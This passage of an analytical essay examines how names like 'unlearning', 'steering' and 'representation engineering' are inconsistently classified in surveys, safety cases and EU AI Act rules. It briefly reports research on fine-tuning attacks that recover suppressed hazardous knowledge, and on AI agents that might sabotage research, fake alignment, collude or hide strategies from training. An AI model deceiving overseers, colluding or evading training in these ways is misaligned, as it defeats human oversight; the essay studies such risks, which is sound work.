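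The code version matters because a paper's description of its method can differ from the code or change between drafts, as with the reversed training schedule in the circuit breakers paper. Panickssery and colleagues published their code, so a strict repeat is possible. A replicator could first reproduce one of the original figures with a fixed version of that code, then change the positions, the scoring or the model one at a time. None of the studies above did this for the full set of seven behaviours. Without those steps, a lower score for "CAA" could come from any of the differences in the table.

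## How literature reviews sort and miss the same methods

Most people rely on literature reviews rather than reading every test of a technique themselves. Reviewers have to decide which papers are about the technique before they can sum up the evidence. Names affect this decision both when reviewers search for papers and when they sort them. Four recent surveys, two on representation engineering, one on interpretability and one on unlearning, differ at both steps.

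### Search terms and inclusion rules

Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers on representation engineering. They started with the 2023 papers on representation engineering, activation addition and inference-time intervention (ITI), and looked for later papers citing them. They also searched for terms such as "activation steering" combined with "language model" or "neural network", and checked the citations of relevant papers. Following citations this way is called snowballing. They searched in September 2024 and do not promise full coverage of papers published after that August.

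To qualify, a paper had to identify how a trained language model represents some concept, then change the model's internal representations to control its behaviour. This rule allows changes to the weights but excludes the related techniques of soft prompts (trained vectors placed in front of the input), decoding methods (which adjust the probabilities of the next word) and activation patching (which replaces activations with those from another input). Excluding soft prompts would rule out *Model Whisper*, even though that paper calls its trained vector a "steering vector".

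In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal workings. Their main criteria are that a study examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. They point out that researchers use basic terms such as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently, so they state which claims each method supports. But they define representation engineering as changing activations "directly, rather than via model weight modification", which contradicts Wehner and colleagues' definition.

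In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) describe the field as using contrasting inputs to detect and edit high-level concepts. Taken literally, this description covers CUT, which compared "novice" and "expert" prompts, but not its successor RMU, which uses a random direction. They call their survey the first review of representation engineering, while Wehner and colleagues call theirs the first comprehensive one. Both surveys date from 2025, so the teams may not have known about each other's work.

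The two teams also differ in how they treat concept activation vectors, which are directions inside a neural network that represent a concept. Wehner and colleagues used the name as a search term, whereas Bartoszcze and colleagues say researchers have not applied the technique much to large language models.

### Where two surveys place seven methods

| Method | Wehner and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
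|---|---|---|
| RMU | Representation engineering by training weights; also under unlearning and concept erasure | Outside their definition of representation engineering; they cite its paper, beside ROME's, on interventions that need fine-grained control |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | Representation engineering by training weights | Outside their definition of representation engineering |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Representation engineering by changing activations | Steering, with a difference of means |
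| ITI | Representation engineering by changing activations | Original paper not cited |
| LoRRA | Representation engineering by training weights | Outside their definition of representation engineering |
| ROME | Model editing, which they contrast with representation engineering | Knowledge editing |
| Subtracting a task vector | Not among their examples of weight editing | Original paper not cited |

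RMU and RR fit awkwardly into Wehner and colleagues' framework. It normally requires a "concept operator", a vector or other object that represents the concept, and they file both methods under a heading for methods without one. They describe both as training activations on harmful text to be close to noise. This is roughly right for RMU, but RR only requires the new activations to be at right angles to the old ones.

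Their summary of LoRRA also differs from the original method. They say it trains a model towards a single direction found by principal component analysis. In the 2023 paper, LoRRA computes a new contrast vector for each training example, and the fixed direction is an optional addition.

Barez and colleagues' definition of representation engineering can include one intervention and exclude another that has the same effect. For example, projecting a direction out of a model's activations can be equivalent to editing it out of the weights, but their definition includes only the first. Wehner and colleagues' definition includes both.

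Wehner and colleagues distinguish representation engineering from model editing by how the change was found. They say model editing looks for useful weight changes without trying to identify a representation in the activations. But ROME's edit depends on a vector that represents the subject of the fact, so the distinction is less clear than they suggest.

Whether PISCES counts as representation engineering may depend on whose definition is used. Barez and colleagues present it as an example of concept erasure. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to an unwanted topic, such as bomb-making. It then breaks down the vectors stored in one of the model's weight matrices into features, reverses the unwanted ones and rebuilds the vectors. PISCES seems to meet Wehner and colleagues' criteria for representation engineering, since it identifies a concept's representation and uses it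 to control the model. It falls outside Barez and colleagues' definition because it edits the weights. Its full name, "Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept Erasure", includes both "suppression" and "erasure", which much of the unlearning literature treats as opposites.

Reviews of unlearning use still other categories. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* counts model editing as a type of unlearning. Its abstract groups "localized model editing" with gradient-based methods, which adjust the weights in many small training steps, but its outline lists model editing among methods that are not gradient-based. Ren and colleagues, as described earlier, class RMU as suppression.

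Bartoszcze and colleagues cite the ROME paper in support of the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and they list "model editing" among their survey's keywords. A reader could therefore find the same paper treated as a rival to representation engineering in one survey and as support for the theory behind it in another.

### A worked search example

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives its exact search terms, so readers can check which papers they would find. Its search of the preprint server arXiv was limited to papers from 2023 or later whose titles contained "unlearn" (or variants such as "unlearning") and either "large language model" or "LLM". The table applies this rule to five papers discussed earlier.

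| Title | Names large language models? | Contains "unlearn"? | Found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Model Unlearning* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning* | No | Yes | No |
| *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* | No | Yes | No |
| *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* | Yes | No | No |
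| *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* | No | No | No |

The search misses four of the five, including the paper that introduced RMU. It also misses the paper that introduced RR, which had the highest unlearning score of the eight methods Che and colleagues compared. It misses their comparison too, because its title refers to tampering attacks instead of unlearning.

Searching titles for "steering" instead would not help with RR, and it would find only two of the four 2023 papers that introduced ways to add a vector to a model's activations. The titles of the other two use "inference-time intervention" and "representation engineering".

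In the survey's Scopus search, the terms could also appear in the abstract or keywords, which gives a paper more chances to match. The IEEE query combines "OR" and "AND" without brackets. Depending on which operator the database applies first, the query could return every paper with "large language model" in the title, even those unrelated to unlearning.

The survey also excludes work from before 2023. Applied strictly, that cutoff rules out the 2022 papers that introduced ROME and task vectors, even though the survey covers model editing and other researchers use task-vector subtraction as an unlearning baseline.

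### Missing evidence and counting it twice

Searching by name can miss relevant evidence. A reviewer who relied only on the arXiv search to learn whether unlearned models keep their protection under attack would miss the comparisons by Che and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, both of which recovered much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. The five titles in the table show that a search can miss the papers most relevant to a question because their titles emphasise the attack or the safety problem. The titles were hand-picked, so they do not show how often this happens.

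A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. A report might combine ten tests of representation engineering from one review with ten tests of unlearning from another. If the same three tests of RMU appear in both reviews, there are only 17 separate tests. If RMU failed all three, the report would count six failures instead of three. The reviewer would catch this by checking the two lists for duplicate papers before adding up the results.

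Grouping different methods together is harder to detect, because a review that does so may still count every paper correctly. Wehner and colleagues say that representation engineering needs no training and that users can switch it on and off. Both claims are true of CAA but would mislead a reader about RMU. RMU involves training, as do LoRRA and RR, and it changes the weights directly, so an operator would need a copy of the original model to undo it.

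Pooling is still reasonable for broad questions, such as whether researchers can influence a model through its internal representations at all. It is less useful for choosing a particular method.

### A pooled comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

Wehner and colleagues also counted how often representation engineering did better than other ways of controlling a model. For each comparison, they took one result per paper, averaged over that paper's tasks. If a paper tested several competing methods of the same type, Wehner and colleagues used the best one, which makes the comparison fairer to those methods. The table gives the number of papers in which representation engineering was better, equal or worse.

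| Compared with | Control of the target behaviour: better / equal / worse | Keeping general abilities: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

Representation engineering seems to do better than fine-tuning in these numbers, but the comparison depends on which methods are counted in each category. Wehner and colleagues count ReFT as representation engineering, whereas the steering benchmark AXBENCH treats a version of it as a fine-tuning baseline. A good result for ReFT would therefore count in favour of representation engineering in the survey but in favour of fine-tuning in AXBENCH.

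The survey's appendix lists the RMU paper among those that compare representation engineering with fine-tuning, but RMU is itself a fine-tuning method. At least seven of the 25 papers on that list propose methods that train weights or adapters, according to the survey's own descriptions.

The choice of boundary could considerably change the size of representation engineering's advantage over fine-tuning, but would not reverse it. If a stricter reviewer removed those seven papers, 19 of the table's 26 comparisons with fine-tuning would remain. The survey does not report the result for each paper, so representation engineering could have won anywhere from 11 to 18 of the 19 (58% to 95%). Even with 11 wins, it would still be ahead, with 5 losses.

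The paper counts do not quite match either. For prompting, the text gives 24 papers, the table adds up to 25, and the appendix lists only 20, one of them twice. Elsewhere, the survey cites three papers in which prompting was sometimes better at making models truthful, but the appendix lists only one of them under prompting. It is unclear whether the table counts the other two.

The mix of published papers is a more serious problem. Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers on representation engineering, which biases the results in its favour. Of 87 papers for which they collected details, 60 mainly proposed improvements to the methods, 22 mainly applied them and only 3 mainly evaluated them. Researchers who propose a method may spend more effort tuning it than tuning its rivals, and may be less likely to publish if it performs worse.

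The count also gives every paper equal weight, so AXBENCH, with its 500 concepts, would count no more than a small study of one behaviour. The results cover aims as different as truthfulness, privacy and predicting types in computer code, so a developer cannot tell from an overall success rate what to expect for any one of them.

Wehner and colleagues leave the warning about bias out of their summary. They write that the comparison "shows" that representation engineering gives more effective control, with less loss of ability, than the alternatives. The claim about ability rests on just 7 papers for prompting, 11 for fine-tuning and 3 for decoding methods.

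Barez and colleagues give nearly the opposite impression. Citing AXBENCH, they say that prompting often does better than methods that intervene inside the model. Their claim is stronger for relying on a direct comparison under one protocol, but that comparison mainly tested adding concepts, so neither survey shows which method works best for suppressing dangerous knowledge or resisting jailbreaks.

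Wehner and colleagues' survey gives a more useful result on the narrower question of how best to calculate a direction from two groups of activations. They looked at seven papers that compared methods such as taking the difference of means, training a probe or using principal component analysis, and the difference of means did best in six. This comparison still mixes models and tasks, but the methods all carry out the same step in a larger procedure, so it is clearer what the winning method was better at.

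### What snowballing recovers

Good reviewers don't rely on keywords alone. Snowballing, or following citations between papers, can find many of the papers that keywords miss. Wehner and colleagues' survey includes the RMU and RR papers, even though none of its search terms appears in their titles. This is probably because both papers cite the 2023 representation engineering paper, one of the three from which the search started. Wehner and colleagues also read every paper themselves. They used a language model to help extract information but found it too unreliable to use unchecked.

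*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also discusses WMDP, although the survey's title search on arXiv would have missed the WMDP paper. The survey supplemented its database searches with a manual review of other sources. This example therefore shows the risk of relying on one query, but not that published surveys overlook everything their keywords miss.

Snowballing can also miss methods, because it depends on which earlier work researchers cite. A search that starts from three papers on steering and representation engineering can easily reach RMU and RR, which use ideas from that field. It is less likely to reach unlearning methods that were developed separately, such as negative preference optimisation, even if they serve the same purpose. Starting from papers in both fields would help. So would searching for the names of benchmarks such as WMDP, because researchers may use the same benchmark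 even if they describe their methods differently.

Long reference lists can also have gaps. Barez and colleagues have nearly 50 pages of references but cite neither the original ITI paper nor the one that introduced task arithmetic. They may have left these out on purpose, but a reader who relied only on their review for the history of steering would miss one of the four methods that established it in 2023.

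## How names carry evidence into safety cases and regulation

Safety cases and regulations bring test results to people who decide whether a company may use or release a model. These people may know a technique only by its name, so mistakes can enter at this step even if every paper behind the decision is accurate.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The claim specifies what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence consists of test results, proofs or records, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic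 and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

The sketch, whose authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, is about a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides which is right. The case rests on four claims, which the paper states both informally and more precisely.

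| Informal version | Precise version |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Training has come close to a state where each debater plays its best strategy |
| Doing well in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest | In that state, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases |
| The agent will not become much less honest during use | With continued training, the share of mistakes stays below ε |
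| The setting tolerates some errors | An error rate of ε cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes |

The precise version is easier to check because the same quantity connects one claim to the next. If ε is 2%, the company has to show both that the error rate stays below 2% and that the company can tolerate a rate of 2%. Evidence that it can tolerate 1% would leave an obvious gap. A word such as "honest" or "unlearned" can also connect two claims, but it may mean something different in each.

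Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. One reason is that nobody knows how to show that a model isn't avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced.

Their wording also shows why searching safety cases for a technique's name can mislead. They use "steer" to mean training with human feedback, and "unlearning" appears in a sample research question that developers might give the agent. Their argument relies on debate training, not on activation steering or unlearning.

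### An invented safety case for "unlearned" knowledge

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a chatbot. In its safety case, the company claims that it used unlearning to remove the model's hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry, so the model can't help anyone build a weapon. As evidence, it cites a paper in which an unlearning method lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to chance, and says it used the same method. This example is invented, though its details resemble real methods described earlier. Here are the answers to the five questions from the first section for this case.

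| Question | Cited paper | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| What does the intervention change? | The model's weights, directly | A LoRA adapter, with the original weights frozen |
| When does it act? | On every query, after one round of training | The same |
| How did the designers compute the change? | First version: fine-tuning towards a "novice" vector | Second version: fine-tuning towards a random direction |
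| What data did they use? | Biology papers | Biology papers and chemistry textbooks |
| What test did it pass? | Multiple-choice questions on biology, with attacks that change only the prompt | The same questions, without attacks |

The paper contains no evidence about chemistry, because its forget set and test cover only biology. Its results also come from an earlier version of the method. The later version might work equally well, but the company would have to show that with its own tests.

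The attacks are a bigger problem. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so tests that change only the prompt do not cover the main threat. If the company distributes the adapter as a separate file, a user can leave it out and run the original model.

The claim also treats suppressed knowledge as if it had been removed. Safety researchers use the term "inability argument" for an argument that a system lacks the ability to cause a certain harm. Chance-level accuracy on a quiz would support such an argument only if the knowledge were gone. If the method merely suppresses the knowledge, the company has to argue instead that attackers can't undo the suppression, which needs different evidence.

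The company could more easily support a narrower claim, such as that accuracy on the public biology questions stays below 35% against attackers who can change only the prompt. The best RMU model that Che and colleagues tested would have met this standard, with 34% accuracy after the strongest input attack. But tampering raised its accuracy to 57%, so the same evidence could help justify serving the model through a website but would not justify publishing the weights.

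Better names would fix only some of the problems in this invented case. A separate name for each version would have exposed the change of method, and "suppression" would have described the result more accurately. The gaps about chemistry and fine-tuning would remain whatever names were used. A reviewer who opened the cited paper would probably notice all of these problems, so the risk is greatest when reviewers rely on a summary.

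### Counting one safeguard twice

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could write a decent safety case by combining independent arguments, even if each has flaws. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, but it depends on the safeguards being independent.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 harmful requests and has two safeguards that each miss 10% of them. The first misses 1,000. If the second makes its mistakes independently of the first, it stops 900 of those, and 100 requests (1%) get past both. If the second is the same mechanism under another name, it misses the same 1,000 requests, and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

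Most pairs of safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p).

With p = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Requests that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of misses compared with independent safeguards.

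Some of the methods described earlier would be easy to count twice. A safety case might list a "circuit breaker" and "test-time unlearning" as separate layers. If the circuit breaker is the harmfulness probe from Zou and colleagues' published paper and the unlearning method is ARIA, both are classifiers that check the model's activations and replace the answer when they detect a problem. They use different features and training data, so they wouldn't miss exactly the same requests. But if each missed 10% of harmful requests, it would be risky to assume that only 1% would get past both.

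A shared name can lead to the opposite mistake. Zou and colleagues call both the probe and representation rerouting "circuit breaking", although the two work quite differently. A reviewer who counted them as one safeguard could underestimate their combined protection.

Knowing how two safeguards work isn't always enough to predict their combined miss rate, because different mechanisms can fail under the same attack. Fine-tuning recovered hazardous knowledge from models that Che and colleagues had treated with eight different methods. The most direct way to find the combined rate is to attack a model that has both safeguards and count how often the attack succeeds.

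### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses across the wider field of AI alignment. They start from "defence in depth", which means stacking several safeguards so that one can fail without causing an accident. They note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and Google DeepMind appeals to it in its approach to misuse. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but still 0.1 when their failures are perfectly correlated.

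Dung and Mai took seven techniques and asked whether each would be likely to fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
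- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways.

They answered by reasoning from the literature and ran no experiments. The table counts the answers in their summary.

| Technique | What it involves | Likely to fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings of answers | 5 | 0 |
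| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Training on another AI's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Training two systems to argue before a judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Changing a model's internal representations | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | Having a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then training a stronger AI on the result | 2 | 0 |
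| Scientist AI | Building a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The first three techniques share five weaknesses, so using all three would add less protection than their number suggests. They are also the cheapest and fit most easily into current training. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI have fewer weaknesses but would be expensive. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because they mostly fail under different conditions.

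The result for representation engineering depends on what the name covers. Dung and Mai use it for both steering with contrast vectors and training circuit breakers, and give one set of answers for both. They call it "a low-cost fine-tuning procedure", which is true of circuit breakers but not of vectors that an operator adds while the model runs. On dangerous generalisation, they worry that the technique might train a model to deceive more effectively, especially in combination with further training. Adding vectors at run time doesn't train the model, so the answer for steering alone might have been different.

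The paper is also inconsistent about the technique's weaknesses. The summary table and the analysis of the technique both include dangerous generalisation, but the later discussion leaves it out. Debate and representation engineering together would cover all seven conditions if the discussion is right, but both would fail under dangerous generalisation if the table is right. The paper also contradicts itself on iterated amplification, which the text describes as possibly prone to deception and collusion but the table lists as prone to neither.

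Dung and Mai also state that there is no evidence that representation engineering significantly reduces performance. That is too favorable, because steering had side effects in the SteeringSafety benchmark and models refused more harmless requests after representation rerouting.

They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't estimate how likely each condition is. Two weaknesses could therefore pose more risk than five. The method could still help someone writing a safety case notice safeguards that fail together, as long as each row covers one intervention rather than every intervention that shares its name.

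### "Substantial modification" and "significant change" in EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products people use, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Both sets of rules can make a company that modifies someone else's AI responsible for the result, but they use different tests to decide when.

For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the test is "substantial modification". Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* summarises the legal definition as a change that the original conformity assessment did not cover and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that whoever makes such a change may become the system's new "provider", the party with most of the legal duties. Many of these duties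 do not apply yet. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

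The threshold is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If the original model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that counts as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

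A company that becomes a provider has to document its modification, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of any new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company also has to assess and reduce the modified model's risks. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

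Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

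The threshold applies only to other companies' modifications. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, never creates a new model under the guidelines. A developer could therefore add an unlearning step to a model, or remove one, and it would legally remain the same model. Anyone who uses an old test result would need to check which weights were tested.

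### Large effects from little computation

Most of the methods in the earlier sections use far less compute than the threshold. Training representation rerouting took about 20 minutes on one GPU. At a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The lowest fallback threshold, a third of 10²³, is nearly 28,000 times as much. Computing a steering vector with contrastive activation addition took even less time.

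Hacker and Holweg argue that computing power alone is a poor measure of how much a modification matters, because fine-tuning on a small amount of data can make a model misbehave widely. They also point out that some changes involve no training at all, such as adding a filter, a system prompt or a collection of documents for the model to consult. Their paper came out in December 2025 but responds to the draft guidelines of April.

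They considered treating all fine-tuning as substantial unless tests show otherwise, but thought this would overburden small companies. Instead, they propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a structured check for major new risks. For example, a model that searches an ordinary company archive would normally pass the check, but one that searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency might not. Either crossing the threshold or failing the check can be enough to make the modifier a provider.

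The final guidelines partly answer this objection, because the one-third figure is only an indication and the main test concerns the change in the model. A modification that uses little computing power but has serious effects could in principle qualify. But companies may treat the figure as the rule. Orrick's summary does so, stating that a modifier who uses more than a third of the original computing power becomes the provider of a new model.

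*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* cites Hacker and Holweg for the argument that the threshold may miss knowledge editing and activation steering. Their paper names neither technique, but it does discuss "jailbreaking" by changing the weights responsible for refusals, which machine learning researchers would probably call model editing. The taxonomy's point therefore follows from their argument, but a lawyer would not find it by searching their paper for "editing" or "steering".

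Hacker and Holweg's proposal could also classify two equivalent forms of steering differently. They write that a substantial modification generally presupposes a change to the model's weights and biases. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output at run time has exactly the same effect as adding it to the layer's stored bias, yet the run-time version would initially be classed as probably insubstantial, while the stored version could count as substantial. Consequence scanning should correct this if it is based on the model's behaviour, which is identical in both cases.

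### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A regulator could instead base a rule on the type of modification, such as fine-tuning the model or altering its safety features. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that such a rule ignores the extent of the change and may not keep up with new techniques. If it covered only fine-tuning, people could develop other ways to make a model more dangerous. Williams et al. also point out that companies could stop just short of a threshold based on the amount of fine-tuning.

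Such a rule would depend heavily on definitions. According to the taxonomy, the AI Act has no technical definition of fine-tuning. Researchers already disagree on whether LoReFT is fine-tuning or representation engineering, and a company using it would have an incentive to choose whichever name carried fewer duties.

Regulators could avoid this by measuring what a modification does. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes measuring a change in behaviour directly by comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions. It also considers indirect measures, such as the amount of computation or data used, and warns that it is hard to decide how much a model should have to change to count as new.

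Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar comparison for deciding who is responsible for harm. A company would run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produced the harmful output, the modifier would normally be responsible. If both did, the original provider would be too. They propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models for these comparisons. The method would work whatever the modification was called, but the tests would have to include tampering, because two models can give the same answers to every prompt and still differ in how easily someone can restore dangerous knowledge.

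Orrick observes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines yet settle who must ensure that a modified model complies with the Act when the change is too small to create a new model. A company that steers or edits someone else's model may therefore have no duty under the rules for general-purpose models to document the change.

A duty to document changes doesn't guarantee useful descriptions either. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers plan changes to an AI model in advance and submit the plan for review. According to the taxonomy, audits found that past and current submissions often lacked the technical details needed to evaluate the model and its changes.

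## Proposals for describing techniques, and objections to them

Regulators and reviewers could ask for more precise descriptions of what a developer did to a model, but they would first need to agree on what a description should contain. Several proposals from 2026 would standardise the names of techniques or add qualifiers to them. Other remedies involve recording an intervention so exactly that its name matters less. None of the 2026 proposals comes with evidence that it reduces mistakes about steering, editing or unlearning.

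### Six dimensions instead of one name

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, from August 2026, describes 48 techniques by their mechanism, goal, data, persistence, scope and model type. A technique gets its own row only if people choose it independently and its profile differs materially from the others. Three of the profiles are roughly as follows.

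| Dimension | Unlearning | Knowledge editing | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: what changes? | Weights, through training or direct arithmetic | Weights, through training or direct arithmetic | Activations |
| Goal: why change it? | Remove knowledge | Update knowledge | Safety |
| Data: what does it need? | A forget set | Tens to hundreds of labelled examples | Unlabelled texts or a few labelled ones |
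| Persistence: how long does it last? | Permanent | Permanent | Only while the model runs |
| Scope: how much of the model? | Part of it, or a new model combined from several | Part of it | Activations only |
| Model type | Most neural networks | Language and multimodal models | Language and multimodal models |

For example, a hospital's change log might say that the developer "fine-tuned" a model on recent hospital data and added new clinical guidelines. An auditor couldn't tell from this whether the original weights changed, or whether the model was trained on the guidelines or looks them up. A clearer entry would list two changes: an adapter trained on the hospital data and an updated collection of documents that the model searches.

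The main table has no separate rows for RMU and representation rerouting (RR), so the profiles below are based on the taxonomy's definitions. They also include GUARD-IT, an activation-steering method presented as unlearning, for comparison.

| Dimension | RMU | RR | GUARD-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Weight update | Weight update | Change to activations |
| Goal | Remove knowledge | Safety | Remove knowledge |
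| Data | Forget set | Requests and responses | Forget set |
| Persistence | Permanent | Permanent | Only while the model runs |
| Scope | Part of the model | Detachable adapter | Activations only |
| Model type | Language model | Language model | Language model |

The taxonomy clearly separates RMU from GUARD-IT, although both are called "unlearning". It separates RMU from RR, as their designers used them, only by goal, data and scope. When Che and colleagues used both methods to remove the same biology knowledge with the same forget set, the methods' entries differed only in RR's use of an adapter. If they had trained RMU with an adapter too, all six entries would have matched, even though the two methods have different loss functions.

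This is because the taxonomy deliberately leaves the loss function out of "mechanism", on the grounds that any loss ends in an update to the weights. It asks developers to document the training procedure separately. CUT and RMU therefore share a profile as well. The six dimensions also leave out two of the five questions in the first section, namely how the designers computed the change and what test it passed. A profile with the goal "remove knowledge" records the developer's aim but doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed.

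Equivalent interventions can also have different profiles, such as a constant steering vector added at run time and the same vector stored in a bias. The distinction is useful to someone who needs to undo the change, but the profiles don't show that both versions behave the same. ARIA falls outside the taxonomy if it counts as an output filter.

The taxonomy's designers compared the profiles mathematically to check how well its nine families of techniques separate. The families overlapped heavily, which the designers had expected because the families are only a navigation aid. They say this analysis does not validate the taxonomy.

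### How a standard taxonomy came ninth

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness among projects that could improve AI security. They interviewed five experts and drew up an initial list of 60 projects, which later grew to 68. Fourteen experts at a workshop then rated the projects' importance from 1 to 5, and seven others rated the effort each would take. Researchers also counted existing efforts and calculated

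cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The importance ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 were converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging. The taxonomy had an average importance of 15.20 and a cost-effectiveness of 0.51, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a hub for security resources. It ranked tenth by score but ninth in the published table, because the table leaves out a higher-scoring project that was already on the list of most important projects.

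The conversion gives a single top rating great weight. The published average and standard deviations fit ten ratings for the taxonomy: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. These convert to a total of 152, with 100 coming from the single 5. If that expert had given a 4, cost-effectiveness would have dropped to about 0.21 and the taxonomy would have missed the top ten. One more 5 in place of a 4 would have raised it to about 0.81, or fifth place in the table. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that the groups were small.

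The ranking is also only indirectly about techniques, because the experts had in mind broad terms such as "AI security", "control" and "alignment", which different communities use differently. But one of the suggested projects, testing whether proposed definitions improve people's understanding, would suit technique names well. Researchers could present the same RMU-treated model to two groups, calling it "unlearned" for one and describing its training and tests for the other, then ask both what an attacker could recover.

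### Qualified terms

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) proposes a remedy for the ambiguity of "alignment" that could also work for the names of techniques. The paper distinguishes three meanings: an AI system does what its developers or users want, it avoids worsening harmful social trends, or it does not pursue goals that could lead to an AI takeover. Progress on one can set back another. For example, making a model hallucinate less could reduce misinformation, but people worried about a takeover may object to making models more capable without specific countermeasures.

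Jha and colleagues ask researchers to state what they are aligning and to what, and to use narrower terms when they study a proxy for the larger goal. An experiment on whether a current model has desirable preferences, for example, would be about "preference alignment". Critics could then question the experiment without rejecting the larger goal, and supporters could debate whether it helps achieve that goal.

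For unlearning, the same rule would require researchers to name what they remove or suppress and the standard they use to judge success. "Unlearning biology" could become "suppressing answers to biology questions against prompt-only attacks". This is longer, but it would stop readers from assuming that the method survives fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues' "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" are shorter versions of the same idea.

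Jha and colleagues anticipate the objection that they offer no survey, citation count or other data to support their case. They reply that researchers need to distinguish the concepts before they can measure conflicts between them. That is a reasonable defence of the distinctions, but it does not show whether authors would adopt the new terms or readers would understand them better. The conflicting 2026 proposals for "unlearning" and "untraining" suggest that agreement will be hard to reach.

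### Who benefits from ambiguity

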